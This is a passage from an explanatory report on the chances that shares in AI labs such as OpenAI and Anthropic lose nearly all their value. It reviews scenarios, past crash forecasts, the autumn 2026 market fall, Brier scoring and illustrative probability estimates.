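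Even so, a rescue might not help shareholders. The government financed General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009, but the old shares still became worthless. When it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80%. Guarantees like those Friar described would help shareholders more, because they would come before bankruptcy and could prevent it.

Other public support would reach only the lenders' customers, not a lab's shareholders. According to Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, private-equity firms have sold risky loans to life insurers they own, and state guaranty funds cover policyholders if such an insurer fails.

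### Other routes to zero

**Interchangeable models** would destroy a lab's margins and push it into the same five steps. *Zero or Hero* argues that only the lab's staff and infrastructure would then have any value. A lab that rents its computing power may then be worth little, because it has little infrastructure to sell and its staff can leave.

**A ban on frontier development** could ruin a lab even if its sales were growing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law, and would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Casar also wants a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's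 prospectus as making building such AI its core business plan, so even the narrower ban could seriously damage the company's share price.

A law that stopped training but let labs keep selling existing models would be much milder than a ban on both. The labs would save on research, and no competitor could overtake them, at least in the United States. They would still owe money for computing power they no longer needed, unless their contracts or a court excused them. If a ban covered existing models too, shareholders probably couldn't count on compensation. When Kansas prohibited alcohol in the 1880s, a brewery lost at least 75% of its $10,000 value, and the Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed its owner nothing. Even without compensation, a lab with $200 billion in cash would have something left if the ban came soon.

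**Nationalisation** normally involves payment. The US constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so shareholders would receive roughly what their shares were worth. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a cheaper method, in which the government could seize only the special shares that carry control and leave everyone else's alone. Anthropic has two classes of these shares, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and neither carries any right to the company's money. One lets a trust elect most of the board, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

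Porcaro thinks compensation might then be far below Anthropic's market value, though he expects lawsuits and calls the approach fairly novel. Ordinary shareholders would keep their claim on profits, so they would lose 99% only if the government ran the company with almost no regard for profit, or if the engineers and customers left.

Milder government hostility has not hurt Anthropic much. Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

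**Liability after a disaster** would have to be enormous to wipe out shareholders. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost it about $65 billion, which Anthropic could pay in cash. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 over wildfire claims it estimated at more than $30 billion, but its shareholders kept their shares, though heavily diluted. An AI-assisted attack or an out-of-control system could do more damage than either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may not be able to cover such an event.

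**Fraud** can wipe out a company's share value fastest, because lenders and customers stop trusting all of its numbers at once. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist, and its shares lost more than 95% of their value in just over a week. A forecaster could watch for an auditor's resignation, late accounts, or profits that never turn into cash. There is no public evidence of fraud at either big lab, but OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic, so fraud there would be harder for outsiders to detect.

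### If AI succeeds too well

Some people expect AI itself to make shares meaningless, either by killing everyone or by changing the economy beyond recognition. Neither outcome has much to do with a bubble, and a lab's shares could be cheap today even if either happened later.

Before its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI gave its investors a similar warning. It advised them to think of their investment as a kind of donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI also capped investors' returns at that time, and any profit above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent.

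Shares might serve no purpose if goods became almost free, and they might lose their value if governments taxed or redistributed most of the profits. Anthropic might also choose to give a great deal away, because it is a public benefit corporation and has to weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. But a radically changed economy is only a weak reason to expect shares to fall to zero, because a share in a leading lab could be worth far more than it is now if AI did most of the world's work and property rights survived.

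No one could profit from a correct forecast of extinction, either. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mocked up a lab's risk factors after one Anthropic researcher estimated the risk at more than 10%. Even if investors took such an estimate seriously, prices would fall only moderately. If a share's annual payment grows 5% a year and investors want a 10% return, the share is worth 20 times the first year's payment. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year. If that yearly risk continued indefinitely, the share would be worth about 16 times the first year's payment, a fall of 19%.

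The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for signs of both expectations in interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer soon, and also if they expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A simplified version of the standard equation is:

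r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's general impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero and γ is 1, then r is 3% when g is 2% and 11% when g is 10%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from many countries, that long-term rates are higher where people expect faster growth.

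Ten-year US government bonds yield 5%, far below 11% even before subtracting inflation, so bond investors as a group don't seem to expect explosive growth or a high risk of extinction within ten years. They could be wrong, and government borrowing also affects interest rates.

By the same equation, an AI boom could lower share prices at first. If the required return rose from 10% to 18%, a payment of $100 due in ten years would be worth $19 today instead of $39. The expected payment would have to double to keep the price the same. The leading labs' profits might well grow that much, but most other companies' probably wouldn't.

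### What could ruin all the labs together

Most of these scenarios would hurt one lab and help its competitors. If OpenAI went bankrupt because customers preferred Claude or Gemini, its remaining customers would need another supplier, and its unused computing power would lower the price Anthropic pays for short-term capacity.

Investors might react less calmly. Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, thinks bubbles usually end with a spectacular event that changes people's minds, and that OpenAI's collapse is the most likely such event (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Scott Galloway warns of ‘nowhere to hide’ in markets*). But his examples of a large fall are Meta, Nvidia and Netflix, which lost 50% to 70% of their value within a year and later rose to new highs.

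Because AI companies share lenders and suppliers, a loss of investor confidence could lead to bankruptcies. Zitron cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the future revenue that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract, and he adds at least $150 billion at smaller cloud firms. If OpenAI defaulted, those firms and their lenders would lose money and might demand stricter terms from Anthropic. Schiff similarly points out that data-centre builders increasingly borrow from the same small group of lenders.

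A freeze in funding would be far more dangerous for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which could go without new money for several years and might benefit from a rival's weakness. A freeze alone would ruin both companies only if it lasted into the 2030s or if Anthropic signed much larger contracts first.

A lasting loss of demand for paid AI could ruin both labs even without a freeze. This might happen if free models became good enough for nearly all work, or if companies found in a recession that they could manage without most of their agents. Suppliers would then have no one else to rent the computing power to, so their claims against the labs would be large, and a failing lab would have few potential buyers.

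Political reaction to a disaster could have a similar effect. If one lab's model caused mass deaths, Congress might halt all AI labs, including those that had done nothing wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their sales and access to new money within weeks of each other, but would still have to pay most of their bills.

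## How forecasts of an AI crash have fared

Critics have been forecasting the end of the AI boom since at least the summer of 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. Marcus, Zitron, Burry, Galloway and Remmelt made such forecasts. So did Tom Siebel, who then ran the software company C3.ai, and Jim Covello, head of stock research at the bank Goldman Sachs. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, made one more recently. People also often quote a calculation by David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, as a crash forecast.

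The table sorts the best-known forecasts by how they stood on 4 December 2026. "Failed" means the deadline passed, or is about to pass, without the event. "Too vague" means no event could have proved the forecast wrong.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics India Magazine, August 2023 | OpenAI might go bankrupt | End of 2024 | Failed |
| Zitron, spring 2024 | An "apocalypse" will hit big technology companies unless AI proves itself | Three quarters | Failed |
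| Marcus, August 2024 | The AI bubble will collapse | Days or weeks, probably by the end of 2024 | Failed |
| Marcus, around New Year 2025 | AI valuations could start to fall | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Remmelt, in his bet | AI revenue will collapse | End of 2026 | Failed |
| Marcus, August 2023 | Price wars will break out and OpenAI will lose its lead | None | Right, but he also doubted a $29bn valuation |
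| Covello, June 2024 | AI spending won't pay off, but the boom may last | None | Partly right |
| Zitron, 2024 | Character.AI will be one of the first big failures | None | Partly right |
| Galloway's company, for 2026 | AI shares will correct, with China as the trigger | End of 2026 | Partly right |
| Zitron, July 2024 | OpenAI can't survive in its current form | "A few more years" | Still open |
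| Burry, November 2025 | Cloud companies will overstate their profits | 2028 | Still open |
| Chanos, September 2026 | New cloud investment will earn less than it costs to finance | Mid-2027 | Still open |
| Siebel, November 2024 | OpenAI could vanish without surprising anyone | None | Too vague |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | The risk of a sharp fall has increased | None | Too vague |

### Forecasts that missed their dates

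In 2023, Analytics India Magazine suggested that OpenAI might be bankrupt by the end of 2024, and news sites around the world repeated the claim. One of the main figures behind it was an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $256 million a year. Microsoft had reportedly agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion, enough to cover that cost for 39 years. OpenAI's real costs were far higher, and it lost about $5 billion in 2024. But that October, investors gave it another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The magazine was right to worry about losses but underestimated how long investors would fund them.

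Marcus made the boldest dated forecast. In the summer of 2024 he predicted in a WIRED essay that the bubble would collapse in 2025. Within days he moved the date up to "days or weeks from now, not months", and likely before the end of 2024, in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*. Mind Matters (2024) dates this post to 3 August. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 3.4% in a worldwide sell-off, but it recovered within weeks. Nvidia's shares ended the year about 25% higher than just before the post.

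Around New Year 2025, Marcus admitted in *Review of past predictions* that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He then made a softer forecast, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from $157 billion to $500 billion. Marcus changed the claim again in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, writing that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". Because he added that valuations might go up before they fell, no share price in 2026 could have contradicted this forecast.

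Anyone who predicts a crash and keeps pushing back the date will probably be right eventually, because markets crash from time to time. Judging their record fairly therefore means counting the earlier misses as well as the final hit.

Zitron's three-quarter deadline passed around the end of 2024. He had expected the "apocalypse" to badly hurt the revenues of the biggest technology companies, but they kept growing. Late that year, in *Godot Isn't Making it*, Zitron noted that he had said in March that generative AI had already peaked. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in early 2024 and is about 25 times that now. The software engineer Dan Luu has checked many of Zitron's predictions. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu looks closely at a talk from November 2024 and sums up its message as "Meta, Google, and Microsoft are dying". Those three companies generated more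 than $400 billion of cash from operations in their 2025 financial years.

Remmelt is almost certain to lose his $5,000 bet, which runs until the end of December. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, against the bet's limit of $8.5 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also far above their limits. His wider forecast of a crash by 2029 is still unresolved.

### What the critics got right

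Marcus has a much better record on the industry than on its valuations. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published in August 2023, he thought it "mighty speculative" that AI revenue, then rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, would grow a thousandfold. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in roughly $130 billion a year, so AI revenue has probably grown a few hundredfold. But he also thought that start-ups worth a few billion dollars might collapse, and by the end of 2024 he counted at least three that larger companies had "quasi-acquired" with little profit for their investors.

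He was also right about price wars and OpenAI's lead. 龙's *AI空头”思考*, a Chinese account of a podcast with Marcus and Chanos, quotes Marcus as saying that token prices have fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. This is plausible for models of a given ability, but the best models have hardly become cheaper. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, and Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5.1.

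His best call on a share price was about Oracle. In September 2025 he described the excitement over its contract with OpenAI as "peak bubble". By 16 November 2026 Oracle's shares had lost about 61%, according to Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*. The S&P 500 rose over the same period, so a general fall in the market can't explain the loss. But "peak bubble" was a year too early for AI shares in general. Nvidia's shares rose by about another third before peaking in October 2026, although by 20 November they had fallen well below their September 2025 price.

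In 2024, Zitron's *Burst Damage* named Character.AI as one of the companies most likely to fail early. It did go bankrupt, but more than two years later, and only after Google had bought out its venture investors at a profit to them.

Covello was more careful than most. In a Goldman Sachs report of June 2024, he asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve and doubted that the spending would pay off. He thought investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses didn't become clearer within 12 to 18 months. It hadn't faded by the end of 2025, perhaps because programmers had found such a use. But Covello also warned that bubbles can take a long time to burst, and he advised clients to keep their shares in the companies supplying AI equipment. Nvidia's shares cost about $126 when the report came out and $187 at the end of 2025. On 20 November 2026 they closed at $125.53, so clients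 who had followed his advice and still held the shares had lost the whole gain since the report.

### Forecasts that nothing could prove wrong

*Silicon Valley CEO warns ‘absolutely there’s a bubble’ in AI valuations* (Confino, 2024) quotes Siebel as saying that "nobody would be surprised" if OpenAI disappeared the following Monday. The forecast names a company and a day, but it only predicts how people would react, so OpenAI's survival doesn't refute it. When Fortune suggested that industry observers would be surprised, Siebel replied that OpenAI had already "disappeared" once, when its board briefly dismissed Altman. He thought Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were fairly priced and called his own company's shares "a bargain". By the end of 2025, those shares had lost more than half their value, while OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled.

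Marcus's August 2023 essay has a similar problem. Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, Marcus called it a "bet" that ChatGPT would turn out to be a dud and wondered whether it was too soon to declare victory. But the essay had given no odds, deadline or definition of a dud, so nobody could win or lose the bet.

The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' shares looked especially expensive. It gave no date or probability. That is reasonable for a central bank, which wants banks to prepare for a fall and doesn't need to predict when it will happen. But the Bank deserves little credit as a forecaster for the fall that came a year later, because it would have taken no blame if prices had kept rising.

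Zitron's later warnings are mostly undated too. Zitron's *The Subprime AI Crisis*, published in September 2024, said that the boom was unsustainable and would "ultimately collapse". On 1 December 2026, Zitron described about $4 trillion of "time-bombs" in the obligations of the labs, their suppliers and the cloud companies, but acknowledged that nobody knows when they might go off. Readers therefore can't check this warning against a date.

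In June 2024 Cahn calculated how much revenue AI would have to bring in to pay for a year's purchases of Nvidia's chips. He doubled Nvidia's expected annual sales to include the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result to leave the companies using it a gross margin of 50%, and arrived at $600 billion. With Nvidia's latest data-centre sales, the same method gives about $1.7 trillion. The labs' $130 billion is far below that, though the comparison exaggerates the gap because chips bought in one year can bring in revenue for several. Cahn's figure is useful for tracking how fast spending is growing relative to revenue, but it can't show when investors will lose patience, and he never forecast a crash by any date.

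### The fall of autumn 2026

US technology shares reached a record on 6 October 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, was then up 18.7% for the year, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*. Over the next six weeks investors began to demand evidence that spending on AI would pay off, and borrowing became harder. In the November elections, voters backed moratoriums on new data centres, and the scandal at Nvidia then made these problems worse.

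The worst week ended on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, lost 10.4%. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) called this its worst week since March 2020. At its low, the index was 20% below its October high. Nvidia's shares fell 22.7% that week. The S&P 500 fell for the seventh day running, its longest losing streak since February 2020. The VIX, which measures how sharply investors expect share prices to move, doubled from 19.3 to 38.5.

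By then, Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value since its October record, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). CoreWeave's shares fell to $39.46, just below their March 2025 IPO price of $40.

The recovery was uneven. Shares jumped on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang, but CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported another sell-off the next day. On 30 November Anthropic rose almost 16% to $106.45. Over November the S&P 500 lost only 3.1%, while the main index of chip makers' shares lost 11.7%, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评* (2026), a Chinese report on the market's close. Investors also moved money from technology into health care and other cheaper shares. By 2 December this had helped the Dow Jones index to its longest winning streak since May 2025, according to Xinhua's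 *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

On 3 December Anthropic closed at its record of $121.04 and the chip index passed 10,000 points. The next day the chip index fell 6.4% (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). An hour before the close, Broadcom was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%. The Associated Press reported that SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo on news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Yet more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so investors were mainly selling AI shares.

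By 3 December the Nasdaq Composite had regained a little over 40% of its losses since October, but a fall on 4 December reduced that to about 30%.

### How far the fall supports the pessimists

| | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 11.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | First-day high to low, 19–25 November 2026 | 36% |
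| Nvidia | 6 October to 20 November 2026 | 47.5% |
| Oracle | September 2025 to 16 November 2026 | about 61% |
| CoreWeave | June 2025 high to 20 November 2026 | about 79% |

None of these falls quite reaches the 80% that marks a severe fall, let alone a wipe-out. Nvidia would have had to drop from about $239 to $2.39 to lose 99%. CoreWeave came closest, but its shares would have had to lose another 95% from $39.46 before people who bought at the June 2025 high were down 99%. The chip index was up 35.9% for the year on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), so people who had owned chip shares since January were mostly well ahead.

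The fall does support forecasts of a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent high. *2026 Predictions* from Prof G Media, Galloway's company, predicted that China would trigger a correction in AI shares. China did play a part, though largely through the scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash "highly likely". Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, expected at least a correction but thought it wouldn't stop work on the most advanced models. Yoon's forecast has been the most accurate of the three so far, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 during the sell-off.

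Forecasters who correctly predicted a correction shouldn't get too much credit, because the S&P 500 has had one about every two years since 1950. At that rate, someone who forecasts a correction every January will be right about 40% of the time without knowing anything about AI.

Transformer also pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI is now seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but that is only about 25 times its annualised revenue, because revenue has grown faster than the valuation. A company can become less overpriced in this way without its investors losing money.

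Marcus's forecasts during the fall had mixed results. On 13 November he wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Five days later Anthropic set an offer price that valued it at $1.51 trillion on the fully diluted count, so he was almost exactly right. Between those dates, he said that it "pretty much looks like game over" for the bubble and warned that Anthropic would find it hard to sell shares during a crash. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, and about two weeks later it was worth $2.2 trillion on the same count.

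Who was right also depends on how a burst bubble is defined. The fall appears to meet the play-money question's requirement of a 15% drop in the Nasdaq 100 blamed on AI, but Nvidia's loss stopped just short of the 50% in Polymarket's rules. A 47.5% fall doesn't make a forecast that AI shares would go to zero half right. A company's value usually falls to zero only when it can't pay its debts, and neither Nvidia nor Anthropic is anywhere near that point.

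### Forecasts still open

Of the open forecasts, Chanos's is the easiest to check. He looks at the extra yearly profit a company earns on each extra dollar it invests. If a cloud company invests another $100 billion and its yearly profit rises by $12 billion, that return is 12%. According to 龙, Chanos says the cloud giants' returns peaked in 2024 and have been falling quickly. If the trend continues, he expects even the best-placed company's return to drop below its cost of capital by the middle of 2027, meaning below the return its lenders and shareholders require. He would need to publish his exact formula for others to check this, since profit and investment can be measured in several ways. If he is right, the cloud giants' shares are probably too expensive, but their older businesses would still be worth a great deal.

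Burry's estimates of overstated profits run to 2028, so nobody can yet say whether they are right. In November 2025 he wrote that he had also bet against Palantir, a data-analysis company, by buying options to sell its shares at $50 each in 2027. The shares were then trading at more than three times that price. In January 2023 he had posted the single word "Sell", and two months later he admitted that he had been wrong.

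In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), Zitron argued that OpenAI could not last more than "a few more years" without technological breakthroughs and "financial wizardry". OpenAI is still operating more than two years later, but his exception is broad enough to cover most of what has kept it going, including better models and enormous funding rounds. By July 2026 he sounded more certain, and seemed to take the company's failure for granted when he attributed "OpenAI's collapse" to the losses it makes on its products (Miami Herald, 2026).

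### Optimists' missed targets

Optimistic forecasts have missed too. Marcus (2026) recalled in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* that in May people were talking about stock-market listings at $1 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about a quarter less than $2 trillion, though its value passed $2 trillion within weeks on a fully diluted basis. In September OpenAI wanted new investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more, but it has since had to lower the price.

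The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below the company's own target. By the standard applied to the critics, that target has failed so far, though December could still narrow the gap. But OpenAI's revenue has more than doubled since the first quarter, so investors who trusted the target were much closer to the truth than those who believed in 2023 that the company was about to go bankrupt.

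On 20 November, at the worst moment of the autumn, David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, told CNN that the decline looked like "a mild cold" and should be over "in a week or two". Two weeks later, most of the loss remained.

OpenAI's forecast for its advertising sales will take longer to check. The company expects them to grow from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030, or about 155% a year. Meta, which has billions of users and has sold advertising for about twenty years, had about $196 billion in advertising sales in 2025.

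### Warnings in earlier booms

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500 closed that day at 744, then more than doubled to 1,527 by March 2000. At the bottom of the dot-com crash in October 2002 it was still at 777. It didn't fall below 744 until the financial crisis, when it reached 677 in March 2009. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, was back below its 1996 level by 2002. An investor who sold on the day of the speech had to wait about six years for lower prices on the Nasdaq and twelve on the S&P 500.

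The financial weekly Barron's did better in March 2000 because it looked at companies' cash. Its survey of 207 internet companies, published ten days after the Nasdaq peaked, found that at least 51 would run out of money within twelve months at their current rate of spending. Many of the 51 soon closed or sold themselves at low prices. The survey included company names, a deadline and a reason the companies would fail, and most AI crash forecasts lack at least one of these.

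Predicting a company's failure from how quickly it is running out of cash can still mislead if investors provide more money or the company cuts its costs. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year unless it raised more. Its shares fell 19% in a day and lost more than 80% over the following fifteen months. Amazon never went bankrupt, and shareholders who held on eventually made very large gains. Suria was right about a severe fall, but anyone who had used his warning to predict that the shares would fall to zero would have been badly wrong.

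In the next boom, critics focused on social media. The hedge-fund manager David Einhorn wrote in April 2014 that a second technology bubble in 15 years was under way, but that he didn't know how much further it could grow. That July the Federal Reserve described the valuations of smaller social-media and biotechnology companies as "substantially stretched". In March 2015 the investor Mark Cuban said the bubble in private start-ups was worse than the one in 2000 because their investors had no market in which to sell.

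Some of the shares did fall a long way. Twitter's shares lost more than 60% of their value between July 2014 and May 2016, but Elon Musk paid more than the July 2014 price when he bought the company in 2022. Facebook's shares roughly tripled between July 2014 and the end of 2019. The Nasdaq Composite more than doubled between Einhorn's letter and the end of 2019, so an investor who sold technology shares in general to avoid Twitter's fall would have missed that gain.

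In 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to talk of a bubble by offering a $100,000 bet. One of its three conditions was that six leading private companies, including Uber, Airbnb and SpaceX, would together be worth at least $200 billion at the start of 2020, about twice their 2015 value. There was no crash, and the companies grew as Altman had predicted, but he would have lost the bet because their combined value was only about $150 billion, less than the figure he had named.

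### How to score a forecaster

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a simple way of scoring probability forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

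Suppose a pessimist gives an 80% chance of a crash within a year, three years in a row, and no crash comes. Each forecast receives a penalty of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the pessimist says 80% again in the fourth year and the crash comes, the penalty for that forecast is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

| Probability given every year | Score after three years without a crash | Score after a crash in the fourth year |
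|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Even after the crash, the pessimist has a worse score than someone who tossed a coin each year. The person who always said 10% scores much better, despite being badly wrong in the fourth year. The best constant forecast is 25%, which is how often the crash happened.

Almost none of the forecasters in this section can be given a Brier score, because they used words such as "likely" and "could" instead of probabilities. If Marcus's "likely before the end of the calendar year" meant 70%, it scores 0.49, but he might say he meant 55%, which scores 0.30. Remmelt and the other Marcus, who bet against him, gave numbers. Unless revenue collapses in the last weeks of December, Remmelt's 25% will score 0.06 and his opponent's 4% will score 0.002. The opponent's lower score is better, but a single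 result can't show that 25% was unreasonable, because events with a 25% chance fail to happen three times out of four.

Wipe-outs are rare, so a single outcome is a poor test of a forecast of zero. Suppose the true chance that a lab's shareholders lose everything is 7%, and one forecaster says 7% while another says 1%. If the lab survives, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0049 and the second 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the less accurate forecaster looks better. It would take about 300 independent forecasts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and there are only two big independent labs. A forecaster's record on milder and more frequent events, such as missed revenue targets or lower valuations in funding rounds, will therefore be a better guide to their judgement than whether they are right about zero.

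## Working out a probability

The model question is how likely shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, or both are to have lost at least 99% of their value by the end of 2031. A forecaster can start from the base rate of 5% to 10% and then estimate the probability of each step toward zero for a particular lab. OpenAI is the better example because it is much further from covering its costs. All the probabilities in the calculation are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

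### One lab

The main route to zero has three parts:

1. **A serious revenue shortfall: 35%.** OpenAI's sales fall so far behind its plans that its savings can't cover the gap. In November 2026 its revenue was about 20% below target, but it had also more than doubled since the first quarter.
2. **No new money, given a shortfall: 30%.** Investors refuse to buy new shares at any price OpenAI could accept. In the autumn of 2026 they refused the first price but invested at a lower one.
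3. **Nothing left for shareholders, given both: 40%.** Suppliers won't accept less or wait longer, and no buyer offers more than OpenAI owes.

0.35 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.042, or about 4%

OpenAI has a serious shortfall in 350 of 1,000 imagined futures. Investors refuse to help in 105 of those 350 (30%), and shareholders lose everything in 42 of those 105 (40%). These two percentages apply only to futures in which the earlier steps have happened. Investors would hardly ever refuse to fund a lab that was meeting its targets, so the chance of a refusal across all 1,000 futures is much lower than 30%.

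The other routes to zero have to be added.

| Route | Illustrative chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| Shortfall, no new money, nothing left | 4.2% |
| A ban on its main business | 0.5% |
| Liability or a political reaction after a disaster | 0.5% |
| Fraud | 0.5% |
| A rescue that leaves the old shareholders with 1% or less | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **6.0%** |

Adding the rows counts some scenarios twice, such as a fraud that also scares off investors, but the error is tiny at these low probabilities.

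The total is within the base-rate range. If it had been 0.5% or 40%, the forecaster would need to explain why OpenAI was so unlike the companies used to calculate the base rate, or look for a mistake.

For Anthropic, a 15% chance of a serious shortfall seems more reasonable, since its cash would last until about 2031 even if its revenue stopped growing. With the other two steps unchanged, the chain gives 1.8%. The other routes might add 1.2 percentage points, less than for OpenAI, because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts and is unlikely to need a desperate rescue. The total of 3% is below the base rate, mainly because Anthropic has more than $200 billion in cash, which very few of the companies in the historical data had.

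These estimates should change as news arrives. If OpenAI had to cancel its 2027 listing because too few investors wanted the shares, a forecaster might raise the probability of the first step to 60% and the second to 50%, which would increase the overall probability from 4% to 12%. If OpenAI listed successfully and raised $100 billion, the forecaster might lower the first two steps to 20% each, and the overall probability would be 1.6%.

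### What a forecast above one half requires

Someone who says that OpenAI will "probably" go to zero is claiming a probability above 50%. If three equally likely steps must all happen, each needs a probability of about 80%, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. A forecaster who is 95% sure of each of two steps still needs to be about 55% sure of the third.

Most critics argue mainly about the first step. But even if a shortfall were certain, the other two steps would bring the probability down to 12% (1 × 0.30 × 0.40). A severe shortfall would make the later steps more likely too, but a critic who relies on this has to argue that the shortfall will be severe, which is a stronger claim than that AI companies will disappoint investors.

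Several quarters of falling revenue at a lab with less than a year's cash might justify 80% for the first step. For the second, the evidence might be a funding round that failed even at a fraction of the last valuation, with existing backers refusing to put in more. For the third, the lab's debts would have to be far above anything a buyer might pay, with suppliers demanding payment in advance or a draft bankruptcy plan that cancels the shares.

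In early December 2026, there was no such evidence for either big lab. OpenAI still had around $100 billion in cash, and investors were still buying its shares. The shares would probably lose most of their value before all three kinds of evidence existed, so it is hard to justify a confident forecast of zero early.

### One lab or all of them

"AI companies will go to zero" usually means all the leading labs, so the forecaster also needs to know how likely they are to fail together. Suppose three labs face a 10% chance of a common shock, such as a lasting loss of demand for paid AI. Each lab has a 50% chance of failing if the shock happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. In either case, the labs fail independently of one another.

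One named lab: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5%

All three: 0.10 × 0.50³ + 0.90 × 0.05³ = 1.26%

Someone who knew only the 9.5% figure and treated the failures as independent would calculate 0.095³, or about 0.09%, which is roughly a fifteenth of the correct answer.

| Outcome | With the common shock | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One named lab fails | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| At least one of the three fails | 22% | 26% |
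| All three fail | 1.3% | 0.09% |

The shock makes it more likely that all three labs fail but less likely that at least one does, because the failures tend to happen together. If one lab has failed, the chance that a second also fails is 29%, three times the original 9.5%, because the first failure is evidence that the shock has happened.

Almost all of the 1.26% comes from the futures in which the shock happens. Anyone who forecasts that every lab will go to zero should therefore explain what the shock would be, how likely it is and how many labs could survive it. Even if the shock were certain, the chance of all three labs failing would be only 12.5%. Raising that above one half would again require each lab to have about an 80% chance of failing.

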